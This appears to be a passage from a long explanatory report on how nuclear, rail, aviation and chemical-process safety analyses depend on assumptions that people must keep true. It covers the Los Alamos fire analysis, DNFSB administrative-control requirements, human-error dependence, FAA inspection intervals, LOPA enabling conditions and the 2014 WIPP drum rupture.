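Los Alamos submitted a new draft analysis in April 2024, the facility's first under the 2014 standard. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025), the draft gives a dose of 257 rem for a fire after an earthquake, or about 7 rem with credit for sprinklers and other controls. The laboratory had upgraded and tested the sprinklers so that it could count on them after an earthquake. The sprinklers cool the room, which reduces the flow of hot air that would carry plutonium out of the building. The leak path factors for the first floor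 are between 1.56% and 6.74%. Applying these factors alone would reduce the dose from 257 rem to between 4 and 17 rem.

In their August 2025 review, the Board's staff found the controls adequate overall but parts of the analysis too optimistic or poorly justified. Their clearest example was combustible material. Engineers had walked through the laboratories, noted the groups of chairs, desks and other objects, and calculated which group would burn most fiercely. That result determines how soon the sprinklers start and so affects the dose to the public.

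The 2014 standard allows this in a mitigated analysis but requires protection for assumptions "commensurate with their importance". The draft contained no specific administrative control on the amount or position of combustibles. Staff could add furniture or computers to a group, and the reviewers had found combustible rubbish left for long periods where it wasn't allowed. An earthquake could also push separate groups together or start several fires at once.

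Los Alamos replied that its general programme for combustible materials already covered this, and that the sprinklers would still work with three times the expected fuel. The Board's staff still recommended formal controls. The threefold margin is useful evidence that the limit needn't be tight, but it is also a good argument for making the limit a formal control, since staff should find it easy to stay within.

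The reviewers also returned to the questions of the interior walls and the movable shielding. The laboratory calculated what would happen if walls fell or doors stood open, and concluded that its original assumptions were more pessimistic. It described the shielding as slow to burn and agreed to document the reason for leaving it out. The reviewers accepted that the laboratory had technical arguments about the specific cases, but pointed out that many other conceivable arrangements of doors, walls and wreckage would let more plutonium out.

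Powered ventilation needs fewer such assumptions. At the department's H-Canyon plant in South Carolina, analysts take the leak path factor from the performance of a sand filter, which lets through 0.11% of the airborne material. At Los Alamos, analysts also have to consider how long workers hold the doors open as they escape. Because a slow evacuation could increase the dose to people outside, the facility began installing emergency lights that can withstand a severe earthquake.

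Even the sprinklers depend partly on people. Their water supply also serves ordinary buildings whose pipes could break in an earthquake, so staff would have to go outside afterwards and close a series of valves by hand. The Board's staff considered this acceptable only as a short-term measure. Los Alamos had expected to finish a separate supply in 2026, but problems with the route of the new pipes could delay it.

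## What makes a procedure reliable enough to keep an assumption true?

A crew that closes valves by hand after an earthquake does a job an automatic valve could do. Engineers would test an automatic valve before relying on it and keep inspecting it afterwards. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's Recommendation 2002-3, *Requirements for the Design, Implementation, and Maintenance of Administrative Controls* (2002), called on the Department of Energy to take as much care over procedures that do the job of important equipment as it would over the equipment itself. The Board had found weak procedures of this kind at three sites.

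### Two rooms at Savannah River

HB-Line processed plutonium at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. To protect the process tanks from fire, its safety analysis limited combustible material in two rooms to the equivalent of 400 pounds of wood (about 180 kg). Staff also had to keep that material a set distance from the tank supports.

But the procedure for controlling combustibles did not cover this part of the plant, so staff could follow it fully without ever applying the limit. The contractor's review found that the area might contain combustibles equivalent to 5,670 pounds of wood, about 14 times the limit. That was enough fuel for a flashover, in which nearly everything in a room ignites at once. The fire could reach 1,200°C and boil off the contents of the tanks.

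The contractor replaced the combustible limit with a limit of 5.5 grams of plutonium per litre in the tanks, so that a fire there wouldn't have unacceptable consequences. This was still an administrative control, but probably a better one, because a laboratory can measure the concentration in a sample. Estimating combustibles in pounds of wood requires somebody to judge how every chair and cable would burn. A few extra boxes in the room also matter much less under the plutonium limit.

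At the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, one wing of a building needed 21 administrative controls against fire. They covered, among other things, solvents, ignition sources and where staff could put combustible materials. The Board found that staff hadn't always updated the controls when plans or equipment changed, and that the contractor's compliance had significant deficiencies. Nobody periodically checked whether the controls still worked.

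Relying on so many controls is difficult even when each one is good. If 21 independent controls were each in order 99% of the time, all of them would be in order only 81% of the time (0.99^21). The Board pointed out that a fire suppression system could replace many of the controls.

The third case was a new process at Los Alamos for recovering plutonium-238. It used a resin to capture plutonium from a solution and acid to wash it off. Acid that is too strong can react violently with the resin, and dried-out resin is also dangerous. The laboratory relied on procedures to prevent both, but planned to start up without putting many of them in its technical safety requirements. The department has to approve any change to those requirements, so a procedure outside them is easier to weaken.

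### What the Board asked for

The Board asked the department to set requirements for any administrative control that did the job of important safety equipment. They had to cover at least five subjects:

| Subject | What it might have meant at HB-Line |
| --- | --- |
| Design attributes that make the control effective and reliable | A limit expressed in items that staff can count, with marked places to store them |
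| Binding limits in the technical safety requirements | The 400-pound limit, with a set response if staff exceed it |
| Training and qualification | Teaching staff to estimate how much fuel an object adds |
| Periodic reverification | Regular surveys of the two rooms |
| Analysis of the causes of failure | Finding out why the procedure omitted the rooms |

The Board wanted the failure analysis to resemble one done after an equipment breakdown. This is hard because investigators can easily stop at "human error". The department warns in its current standard on these controls that such a finding gives little information about how to prevent a repeat. At HB-Line, reminding staff to follow the procedure would not have helped.

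### From recommendation to standard

Abraham (2003), then energy secretary, accepted the recommendation within two months. He agreed that the department had to preserve the critical assumptions behind its safety analyses, including any that depended on administrative controls.

The Department of Energy's *Implementation Plan for Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2002-3* (2003) explains how the problem arose. When the department wrote its guidance, it hadn't anticipated how heavily sites would rely on procedures. Sites sometimes used procedures because they couldn't qualify a device for safety service, or because a device would cost too much for a building with only a few years left. The department had also set out its expectations less clearly for procedures than for equipment, and had spread them over several documents.

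The Department of Energy responded by creating the class of specific administrative controls. *Specific Administrative Controls* (2004) gave guidance on them in a single standard, and sites then reviewed their existing controls. The department's chronology of the correspondence, *Recommendation 2002-3, Requirements for the Design, Implementation, and Maintenance of Administrative Controls*, lists reports on these reviews from 2005 and 2006. The department asked the Board to close the recommendation in January 2007, but the Board set a further reporting requirement that July. The Board closed the recommendation in October 2013, when its chairman, Winokur (2013), wrote that the department's actions were sufficient.

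The Department of Energy's *Specific Administrative Controls* (2016), the current edition, describes how to design a control that depends on an operator's action. The designers have to evaluate:

- whether the instructions are clear and how difficult the task is;
- whether the alarms, indicators and other equipment suit the people who use them;
- how much time operators have, including time to recover from a mistake; and
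- the effects of noise, heat, protective clothing and any danger in the area.

Operators can show in a dry run or an exercise that they can finish the task in the time the analysis assumes. The department wants people who didn't design the control to judge the result. It also expects the site to verify each control before operation and periodically afterwards. Some controls also depend on personal abilities, such as distinguishing colours or reaching an awkward place.

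### How much does a second check help?

Having a second person check the first person's work is a common way to strengthen a procedure. The check's value depends on whether the checker would notice the first person's mistake, which analysts assess as dependence.

The classic method for estimating the probability of human error in a procedure comes from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), a draft that Sandia Laboratories prepared for the NRC. An analyst divides a task into steps, assigns each step an error probability, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the probabilities. A simple slip typically has a probability of 0.003, or 3 in 1,000 attempts.

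If the checker also makes an error 3 times in 1,000, and the two people are fully independent, the chance that both fail is:

*0.003 × 0.003 = 0.000009*

That is 9 in a million. But two people on the same shift often share the same training, the same paperwork and the same expectation that everything is fine. The handbook therefore defines five levels of dependence. Write N for the probability that the checker would fail if working independently. With high dependence, the probability that the checker misses an error the first person has already made is (1 + N) ÷ 2, or about 0.5. The chance that both fail is then:

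*0.003 × 0.5015 ≈ 0.0015*

The second check only halves the error rate, and the result is 167 times worse than the calculation for independent people.

The invented chemical store, which could exceed its limit for only 53 minutes a year, shows why this matters. Suppose that the store receives 1,000 deliveries a year, and that a clerk's error puts it over the limit for twelve hours, until the next count. Without a second check, the store would be over its limit for 36 hours a year. With one, the result depends on the level of dependence:

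| Dependence | Probability that the checker misses the error | Probability that both fail | Time over the limit each year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | N = 0.003 | 0.000009 | 6 minutes |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 = 0.053 | 0.00016 | 1.9 hours |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 = 0.145 | 0.00044 | 5.2 hours |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 = 0.50 | 0.0015 | 18 hours |
| Complete | 1 | 0.003 | 36 hours |

Only a fully independent check keeps the store within its allowance. Even low dependence uses more than twice the permitted time.

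The formulas are less exact than they look. The handbook gives no documented technical basis for the strength of each level and recommends revising the values as data become available, but analysts have kept using them unchanged. The formulas are accurate enough to show that assuming independence can make a procedure look a hundred times better than it is, but not to distinguish 1.9 hours from 2.5.

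The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a newer model in May 2021 that draws on behavioural and cognitive science. An analyst using it asks how the first failure changes the situation for the next person. For example, a clerk's wrong log entry could mislead a supervisor about how full the store is. The analyst identifies which kind of mental failure becomes more likely and which features of the situation make it so. This takes more work than choosing one of five levels, but it can suggest a remedy, such as having the supervisor count the drums before seeing the log.

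The numbers in the newer approach also need support. The NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how a related method combines the effects of such features on the probability of error.

A check isn't independent just because a different person does it. The Department of Energy's 2016 standard gives the example of sampling waste before a transfer. Staff can take two samples from different places and send them to different laboratories, so that one contaminated sample or one badly calibrated instrument can't spoil both results. They can also compare a laboratory result with the reading from a radiation monitor on the transfer pipe, which measures the same thing in a different way. The test of the ultrasonic meters at Byron lacked this kind of independence.

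### What assessors found twenty years later

The Department of Energy's independent assessment office later examined how well the department's system was working. Between 2020 and 2023, it visited eight sites and reviewed 91 specific administrative controls and 61 ordinary ones. The results are in *Independent Assessment of Specific Administrative Controls for Nuclear Safety* (2024).

| Finding | Number of controls |
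| --- | --- |
| The description or evaluation didn't follow the required format | 43 of 91 specific controls |
| The control relied on equipment whose importance to safety nobody had identified or evaluated | 21 of 91 |
| The evaluation or the performance criteria were inadequate | 16 of 91 |
| The working documents didn't adequately include the required limits | 6 of 91 |
| The safety analysis wrongly credited an ordinary control with reducing risk | 29 of 61 ordinary controls |

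The first figure is less serious than it sounds, because in many cases the missing information was elsewhere in the safety analysis. The assessors also chose sites where an earlier document review had raised concerns, although they had noted similar problems at eight other sites.

The last finding is more serious because crediting an ordinary administrative control, such as a general fire safety programme, makes the calculated risk too low. Ordinary controls don't go through the evaluation that a specific administrative control requires. In the most extreme case, analysts credited such a programme with preventing exposures after an earthquake. Without that credit, the estimated dose to workers would exceed the department's threshold by thousands of rem, and the dose to the public would be close to the 25-rem guideline.

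The assessors found no imminent danger, and they thought staff at every site knew how to carry out the controls. Most of the weaknesses were in how engineers had designed and documented the controls, and the department's oversight had let those weaknesses persist. One control had no working document. For another, the binding requirements could allow staff to check less often than the analysis assumed.

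The 2016 standard's legal status may be part of the explanation. The department hadn't made either edition mandatory, and seven of the eight sites treated the standard as optional guidance or used only selected parts of it. The assessors recommended putting the main requirements into a new order on nuclear safety.

Connery (2024), then the Board's chair, objected that an earlier draft of that order would require a specific administrative control only where it was the sole control credited against an accident. For an accident with an unmitigated dose of 80 rem at the site boundary, the 2014 standard requires important equipment or specific administrative controls to bring the dose below 25 rem. Under the draft, a single device could have reduced the dose to 60 rem, and the site could have credited a general emergency programme with the rest of the reduction.

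According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026), the latest draft of the order resolved its outstanding concerns, but work had stopped by March 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) told Congress in May that three deliverables under the wider reform programme were late. In August the department issued its revised order on facility safety, which requires designers of new facilities and major modifications to identify the specific administrative controls needed. The department refers designers to each site's contract for the standard on those controls. Some of the most detailed requirements still depend on what a contractor has agreed to, more than twenty years after the Board asked for binding ones.

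### How practice moves away from the procedure

A procedure may stop working without anyone deciding to change it. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that people at work keep looking for ways to save effort and money, and that this gradually moves them towards the limit of safe operation. A worker skips a second count on a busy night and nothing goes wrong, so skipping it seems reasonable the next time. Because accidents are rare, workers seldom learn from experience that the habit is unsafe.

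The Department of Energy's records contain limited direct evidence of how reliably staff carry out controls during routine work. Staff carried them out competently when assessors were present, but people follow steps more carefully when they know an inspector is watching. Contractors at five of the eight sites didn't periodically verify the controls by observing the work, walking through the procedures or holding exercises. They mostly compared documents with other documents, which can't show what staff do on an ordinary shift.

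There is clearer evidence of plants changing while their procedures stayed the same. At Y-12, plans and equipment changed, but the fire controls did not always change with them. Even where a procedure is current, the plant may not match it. At Los Alamos, reviewers saw rubbish in places where it was forbidden. HB-Line is a weaker example because its procedure never covered the rooms.

Sites can look for both problems. At Savannah River, a department field office assesses a sample of the controls every three years, much as its engineers assess safety equipment. The assessors recommended that other offices copy this practice. The Pantex weapons plant in Texas makes named people responsible for particular controls.

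But a review every three years can't replace frequent measurement of the condition itself. If a control can fail unnoticed at any time between reviews, it will on average have been out of order for a year and a half when somebody finds out. That delay might be tolerable for a training programme, but at the chemical store someone or something has to keep counting the drums.

### Leveson's leading indicators

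Companies often judge safety by counting things that have already gone wrong, such as leaks or minor injuries. In the 2015 paper that describes the Boeing batteries, Leveson proposes deriving warning signs from the assumptions in the safety analysis. A leading indicator, in this sense, is a sign that a particular assumption has failed, is weakening or may soon fail.

Engineers begin by writing down the assumptions behind the design and the hazard analysis. For each important one, they then plan several kinds of response, which would look something like this for the combustible limit at HB-Line:

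| Leveson's term | Purpose | Possible use at HB-Line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shaping action | Keep the assumption true | Provide metal cabinets for packaging |
| Hedging action | Limit the harm if it fails anyway | Limit the plutonium in the tanks |
| Signpost | Name a future event that should prompt a review | Review the limit before any construction work in the rooms |
| Assumption check | Find out whether it still holds | Survey the rooms every month |

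They also decide in advance what to do if a check fails. Without such a plan, managers may spend weeks debating whether a bad result means anything.

A trend can show that a limit is likely to be exceeded while staff are still obeying it. Suppose three monthly surveys find the equivalent of 150, 230 and 310 pounds of wood. Nobody has broken the 400-pound limit, but at that rate the rooms will exceed it in the second month after the last survey. An inspector who records only "compliant" or "not compliant" would miss the increase.

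The source of an indicator matters as much as its trend. An audit of HB-Line's combustible procedure could have confirmed that staff followed it in every listed room and still missed the two rooms it left out. If managers had used an indicator derived from the safety analysis, someone would have checked those two rooms.

Leveson's method can't help with an assumption nobody has recognised, and a large plant may have more assumptions than staff can usefully monitor. She supports the method with reasoning and past accidents, but not with a trial comparing plants with and without it. Still, surveying a room takes few resources and provides the periodic reverification that the Board asked for in 2002.

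### Conditions that no device can hold

The Department of Energy prefers equipment to procedures because human performance is uncertain. If a site chooses a procedure, the department expects it to explain which devices it considered and why it rejected them. This preference is easy to defend at Y-12, where a single suppression system could have replaced many of the 21 rules.

Equipment still depends on people, though, and many procedures only work if the equipment does, as with the 21 controls that relied on unexamined equipment. An operator who must respond to an alarm can't do so if it is broken, so the department expects sites to give such equipment the same safety grade as the control it supports, or to justify not doing so.

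For some conditions there is no adequate device. The department says that equipment can't normally control how much radioactive material a facility holds, so limits on that material are the main exception to its rule against starting an analysis from a condition people maintain. A rack can still limit the number of containers, and a locked port can block a delivery, but neither can detect an incorrect label on a drum.

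Where people have to keep the condition true, the operator can leave a margin for their mistakes. The department usually prefers an absolute limit on radioactive material, which staff violate as soon as they exceed it. If a site can justify it, the department also allows a working limit at, say, 90% of the amount in the safety analysis, with a fixed time for staff to correct a breach. The site must still tell the department about a possible flaw in its safety analysis if the total exceeds the analysed amount.

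The department's sample limit for a waste store allows 1,800 units of radioactivity in total, with less than 150 in any drum and less than 300 in any large box. If the total is too high, staff have one hour to stop deliveries and three weeks to bring it down. If 1,800 were 90% of the analysed amount, the analysis would cover 2,000 units, a margin of 200. A full store would still be within its safety case with one extra drum, but might not be with one extra large box, so it would need a wider margin or a stricter check on boxes.

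## How do rail, aviation and the process industry pass assumed conditions to operators?

At the nuclear sites described so far, the organisation that runs a plant is usually responsible for its safety analysis. In rail and aviation, a manufacturer often writes the analysis, and a railway or airline has to keep the assumptions in it true. In the process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants, the analysts and operators may work for the same company, but the analysts still have to pass their assumptions to the operators.

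### Rail: conditions that travel with the equipment

A company may sell its signalling equipment to many railways, so it states in the safety case what users must do. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, calls these requirements safety-related application conditions. CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, published the latest edition, *Railway Application* (2026), in May. Conflicting national standards can remain in force until the end of May 2029.

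The conditions matter because much of the safety argument is generic. A generic safety case covers a product or a class of uses for it, while a specific one covers a single installation, such as the signals at one station. CENELEC wants railways in different countries to accept one another's approvals of generic products, but doesn't extend this to specific installations. A railway can therefore rely on an analysis done for somebody else, provided it meets the conditions attached to it.

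An axle counter counts the wheels that enter and leave a section of track, so that signallers know whether a train is still there. In an invented example, its maker sells it to an integrator, a company that combines such products into a complete signalling system and hands that system to the railway.

| Condition in the maker's safety case | What the integrator does | What the railway does |
| --- | --- | --- |
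| The cabinet stays below 70°C | Installs cooling and shows that it is adequate | Maintains the cooling |
| Technicians test the counter every 12 months | Passes the condition on | Adds the test to its maintenance plan |
| After a reset, someone confirms that the track is empty before trains run at normal speed | Passes the condition on | Writes a rule for signallers and trains them |

Under EN 50129, a safety case must either show that the system meets each condition in the cases it relies on or carry that condition forward into its own list. By the time the railway has a specific safety case, the list should give evidence for each condition or name a procedure that keeps it true. The list is the main record, but for the annual test the railway also needs the technicians' test reports.

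If the railway can't meet a condition before the system enters service, the specific safety case has a gap. Somebody must then change the design, find another measure that does the same job, or restrict how trains use the line. If technicians miss a test once the system is in service, the railway is operating outside the safety case it accepted, much as Millstone was when the seawater became too warm.

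In the standard, CENELEC mostly specifies what evidence is needed and leaves open who produces it, as long as the people in different roles are independent of one another. According to BSI's *Railway application*, the British standards body's description of EN 50129, the standard is also meant for safety authorities but sets no approval process for them. The contract or the law therefore has to specify who accepts a condition.

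Conditions are harder to pass on when there are many of them. Suppose a project uses 20 products with 30 conditions each, and each of two handovers loses 1% of the conditions. About 12 of the 600 would then never reach anyone who could act on them. An application guide from Slovenia's standards body, SIST (2010), includes diagrams for classifying application conditions and for managing them alongside "exported constraints", limits that one party passes to another. CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2018), the previous edition of EN 50129, replaced the guide.

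Vague conditions cause trouble in rail, as they do in nuclear operating rules. If a manufacturer writes "the operator shall maintain the equipment adequately", it fills a gap in its own safety case but gives the railway nothing it can check, so a good integrator would send the condition back.

### Aviation: inspections for hidden failures

Airliners have backups for most important equipment, and a backup can fail without anyone noticing. The aircraft then flies normally but may be one more failure away from a crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls an unnoticed failure latent, and calls it significant if it could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome.

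A safety analysis has to assume how long a latent failure can go undetected. If that time depends on an inspection, the manufacturer may have to make the inspection a certification maintenance requirement, a scheduled task that becomes a limitation of the aircraft's design approval. Manufacturers had long used these requirements, but they weren't mandatory under the regulations until the FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) took effect that September.

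Section 25.1309 of the US regulations requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean about 1 in a billion per flight hour. No single failure may cause one. The 2024 rule adds requirements for catastrophes that need only two failures, if either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that:

- further protection against the combination is impractical;
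- once the hidden failure is present, the chance of the catastrophe is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour; and
- the chance that the hidden failure is present is no more than 1 in 1,000.

The inspection interval follows from these numbers. Suppose a backup valve fails once in 500,000 flight hours on average, and only an inspection can reveal the failure. The chance that it has failed is roughly its failure rate multiplied by the time since the last inspection, so the longest permitted interval is:

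*0.001 ÷ 0.000002 per hour = 500 hours*

If the main valve fails once in a million hours, the chance of losing both is 0.001 × 0.000001, or 1 in a billion per flight hour, which just meets the overall target. But if the main valve fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that the backup has failed must be ten times lower. The inspection interval then drops to 50 hours, or every five days for an aircraft that flies ten hours a day.

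A sensor may then be preferable to periodic checks. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the rule, calls such checks undesirable and says manufacturers shouldn't use them in place of practical, reliable monitoring. Extra equipment can also remove the problem. After a Lauda Air aircraft crashed because of a dual failure in its thrust reverser system, the FAA required a third lock, so the same accident would require three failures.

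FAA originally proposed the 1 in 1,000 limit for every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would be burdensome where many other failures would also have to occur. FAA moved the general limit into guidance and kept it binding only for the two-failure cases. It also accepted Garmin's request for an exemption from the general duty to eliminate latent failures or shorten the time they stay hidden. The exemption applies if the system still meets its safety targets when the analyst assumes that the hidden failure has already happened, which is similar to assuming that the chemical store is full of drums.

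More frequent inspection isn't always safer. The FAA recognises that opening up complicated equipment beside a runway can introduce mistakes, and that it may be better to check for some failures at a maintenance facility, even if that means waiting longer.

### How an inspection becomes compulsory

The manufacturer's safety engineers identify candidate tasks. The FAA's *Certification Maintenance Requirements* (2011) recommends that a committee from the manufacturer, the airlines and the FAA review them. The committee can adjust one interval to offset a change in another. For example, if three failures would have to coincide, inspecting one part more often may allow fewer inspections of another. But once a task becomes a certification maintenance requirement, its interval should depend only on the safety analysis.

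The committee can also suggest that an ordinary maintenance task would serve the same purpose as a compulsory one. Airlines have more freedom to adjust ordinary tasks, so some manufacturers have set them at half the interval that the safety analysis allows. In the valve example, that would mean an inspection every 250 hours. The FAA's *N 8900.541* (2020), a notice about maintenance programmes, forbids airlines from extending the interval beyond what the compulsory task would have had.

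The FAA gives final approval to the requirements, which then go into the airworthiness limitations section of the aircraft's maintenance instructions. US operating rules forbid anyone to fly an aircraft that doesn't comply with that section. The airline must keep maintenance records showing that it did each task on time.

The manufacturer can define a short extension in advance for unexpected events, perhaps 10% of the interval, which an airline may use on one aircraft if its local regulator agrees. In the example, waiting 550 hours instead of 500 would raise the chance of a failed backup valve from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000. The FAA doesn't allow airlines to use repeated extensions as a substitute for good management.

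In its 2011 guidance, *Certification Maintenance Requirements*, the FAA states that an airline may not justify inspecting less often by pointing to inspections that found nothing wrong. The FAA repeats this in a draft replacement with the same title, which ARSA (2026), the trade association for aircraft repair stations, dates to 4 May.

If the backup valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed at each inspection, an airline has a 90% chance of finding no failures in 100 inspections. If the valve fails four times as often as the manufacturer assumed, the airline still has a 67% chance of finding none. One airline's clean record therefore can't show whether the manufacturer's assumption is sound. This supports the FAA, which generally wants experience from the whole world fleet showing that the assumed failure rate was too pessimistic, followed by a new calculation.

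### What the interval takes for granted

The 500-hour interval depends on the assumed failure rate. The FAA expects manufacturers to identify and justify assumptions like this one in the safety analysis. If they can't validate a critical assumption, they should make the analysis or the design more conservative, or show that the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong. ONR takes a similar position on nuclear plants.

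The interval also depends on people doing the inspection properly. The FAA doesn't currently consider it feasible to quantify crew or maintenance errors. Analysts may assume that reasonable maintenance tasks are done correctly, but they should also consider the mistakes mechanics are likely to make. They may also assume that pilots respond correctly to a failure if the signs are recognisable and the workload isn't excessive. This assumption about pilots came under scrutiny after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

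This approach is fairly safe for inspections that miss failures only occasionally and at random. If mechanics miss a failed backup valve one time in ten, the chance that it has failed by the end of an interval rises only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.1 in 1,000, because the next inspection will probably find it. But if the inspection can't detect this kind of failure at all, the chance would reach about 4% after 20,000 flight hours, or 40 times the limit, even if the airline never missed an inspection. The draft guidance sensibly asks manufacturers to verify, by test and analysis as necessary, that each task detects the failure.

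Wear is harder to handle because the failure rate can change. The FAA gives the example of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in 2000, killing all 88 people on board. Insufficient lubrication had caused a part in the tail's control system to wear much faster than normal. An inspection interval based on normal wear would be too long for a part wearing that fast.

### The process industry: a share of the year

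Many chemical companies use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a process has enough safeguards. An analyst takes one accident scenario and multiplies a few numbers:

*frequency of harm = frequency of the initiating event × enabling condition × chance that the protection layers fail × conditional modifiers*

An enabling condition is a state that must exist for the scenario to happen but doesn't cause it. *When AND When NOT to Use Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers*, guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), gives the example of a unit that is dangerous only while feeding directly from a transport container. AIChE's *Time at Risk Enabling conditions* also lists seasonal risks and production campaigns.

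Conditional modifiers concern what happens later in the sequence, such as the chance that a flammable release ignites or that somebody is close enough to be hurt. *Use and Misuse of Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* notes that companies that judge risk by releases of material instead of harm to people don't use them.

In slides on the method, the consultancy Primatech (2013) multiplies the frequency of a scenario by the fraction of time the process is at risk. Suppose a plant normally draws a chemical from a storage tank, but draws it from road tankers while the tank is being serviced. The chemical in the tankers is more concentrated, so a loss of cooling could then cause an explosion. The analyst assumes the plant uses tankers for 10% of the year.

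| Factor | Tankers 10% of the year | Tankers 50% of the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losses of cooling per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of the year in the hazardous mode | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the automatic shutdown fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance that someone is within reach of the explosion | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fatal accidents per year | 0.00001 (1 in 100,000) | 0.00005 (1 in 20,000) |

If the company's limit is 1 in 100,000 a year, the plant just meets it on the original assumption. Then the storage tank leaks, and repairs force the plant to run from tankers for half the year. The risk is now five times the limit, although the cooling and the shutdown system are as reliable as before and every worker has followed the procedures. Another safeguard that fails 1 time in 10 would reduce the risk to 1 in 200,000 a year, but somebody has to notice that the plant needs it.

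The true risk could be higher. AIChE requires the operating state to be independent of the rest of the sequence, and it may not be here. Unloading tankers takes people, so the chance that someone is nearby might be 50% in this mode instead of 10%. With tankers in use for half the year, the risk would then be 1 in 4,000, or 25 times the limit.

*CM and EC* (2026), a consultancy's paper on these factors, cautions analysts about taking credit for the share of time at risk, partly because a failure can occur before the risky period and go unnoticed. If the cooling pump is a standby that runs only in tanker mode, it could fail at any time of year and nobody would know until the first tanker arrived. Most of its failures would then lead to danger, so multiplying by 10% would make the risk look up to ten times too low. The risk depends on how long the failure can stay hidden, as with the aircraft's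 backup valve.

A yearly average also hides how dangerous the bad weeks are. While the plant is using tankers, people nearby face risk at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the company's limit. The FAA addresses this in its two-failure cases by limiting both the average risk over all flights and the risk once a hidden failure is present. LOPA's basic formula has no such limit, though AIChE's book on enabling conditions and conditional modifiers includes an appendix on peak risk.

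Specialists disagree about how far to trust these factors. *Use and Misuse of Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* argues that they make the estimate more accurate, but that analysts who misuse them can grossly misjudge a risk. *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), by originators of the method, describes LOPA as simplified arithmetic that depends on rigid rules, and says that newer textbooks, including the one on these factors, set "dangerous precedents".

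The critics have a point about incentives. A team that needs to reduce its estimate tenfold can either buy another shutdown system or, at no immediate cost, write down that the plant is in the hazardous mode only 10% of the time. The Department of Energy generally forbids this kind of starting assumption in an unmitigated analysis, because only people keep it true. Leaving the factor out would be too strict for a plant that does use tankers for five weeks a year, but a company that includes it should treat the five weeks as a limit.

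That requires a record, most obviously a running count of the days in tanker mode. Someone should be responsible for the count and for a stated response when it reaches 36 days, such as stopping production or adding a safeguard. Conditional modifiers need the same care, and AIChE's book has a section on documenting, managing and validating them. US process safety rules require companies to manage changes to a process and to revisit their hazard analyses at least every five years. But someone who hasn't read the analysis may not recognize a longer tank repair as a change, so the plant could run at five times the acceptable risk for up to five years before the next required review.

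### Can the receiver refuse?

A condition that the operator can't meet is easiest to fix before anyone relies on it. Whether it is fixed that early depends on whether the operator can refuse it, which differs between rail, aviation and the process industry.

A European railway has the strongest right to refuse an assumed condition. According to *Safety Management*, by the engineering consultancy Ricardo, EU Regulation 402/2013 sets out how railways assess the risk of changes. It allows a company that needs a safety measure it can't carry out itself to transfer the hazard to another company only if that company agrees. In the axle counter example, the railway could refuse to have signallers confirm that the track is empty and ask for an automatic check instead. This right is less useful if the railway learns of the condition after it has paid for the equipment and announced an opening date.

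Airlines can object to a maintenance task but can't veto it. Their representatives may sit on the committee that reviews the tasks, and airlines also have a voice in the industry committee that manages ordinary maintenance. But under the FAA's 2011 guidance, if the industry committee rejects a task proposed as ordinary, flexible maintenance, the task becomes a compulsory certification maintenance requirement. The 2026 draft keeps this arrangement but makes the review committee optional, which could leave airlines with less influence. An airline that buys the aircraft years later must accept the task intervals or persuade the manufacturer and the FAA to change them.

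This seems acceptable in aviation because an inspection every 500 hours is a definite task, and the regulator has already asked whether mechanics can reasonably do it. An airline that can't do it also has a clear alternative, which is to ground the aircraft.

A chemical plant manager could refuse a condition more easily than a railway or an airline could. If the manager can't promise to keep tanker use below 10%, the analyst can assume 100% and the company can add a safeguard. But the analyst has to ask, because the manager can't refuse a condition that nobody has pointed out. A railway receives a supplier's condition as a demand, and an airline receives a list of compulsory tasks, whereas the plant manager may receive only a risk estimate in which the 10% appears only in the calculation.

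## What have accidents shown about assumptions that proved false?

A false assumption often does no harm. Byron's reactors may have run above their licensed power for years, but other margins in the analysis were large enough. Margins did not prevent a US waste drum from bursting in 2014, a British military aircraft from catching fire in 2006, or two Boeing 737 MAX airliners from crashing in 2018 and 2019.

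Accidents like these can't show how often assumptions fail, since people study them because an assumption failed. Suppose the safety cases in some industry contain 50,000 assumptions, and investigators trace accidents to three that were false. The other 49,997 might all be true, or 5,000 of them might be false and not have led to an accident yet. Official investigations are much better evidence of how a particular assumption failed, since investigators can read the documents and question the people involved. But investigators also know which assumption mattered, while before the accident it may have been one of hundreds, with nothing to single it out.

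### The waste drum from Los Alamos

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is the Department of Energy's underground repository in New Mexico for transuranic waste, which is contaminated with plutonium or other elements heavier than uranium. Other sites pack the waste, so WIPP's safety analysis relied on every drum meeting the plant's acceptance criteria, the rules on what a container may hold.

This assumption rested largely on records. A site describes its waste using "acceptable knowledge", the department's term for an account of the processes that produced the waste and the chemicals involved. A certification programme then confirms that the waste meets the criteria. WIPP had also accepted waste since March 1999, so by 2014 it had 15 years of experience.

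Late on 14 February 2014, a waste drum burst underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP). Moon, Barkley and Poppiti (2017) explain in *Implementation of Chemical Evaluation Requirements for Transuranic Waste Disposal* that the drum contained nitrate salts, which supply oxygen, mixed with an organic absorbent, which acts as fuel. The mixture heated until the pressure broke the lid's locking ring, and radioactive material spread through the mine and its ventilation system. According to the Department of Energy's *Operating Experience Summary* (2015), 21 people had low levels of internal contamination, and monitoring detected traces of the release outside the site. WIPP did not reopen until January 2017.

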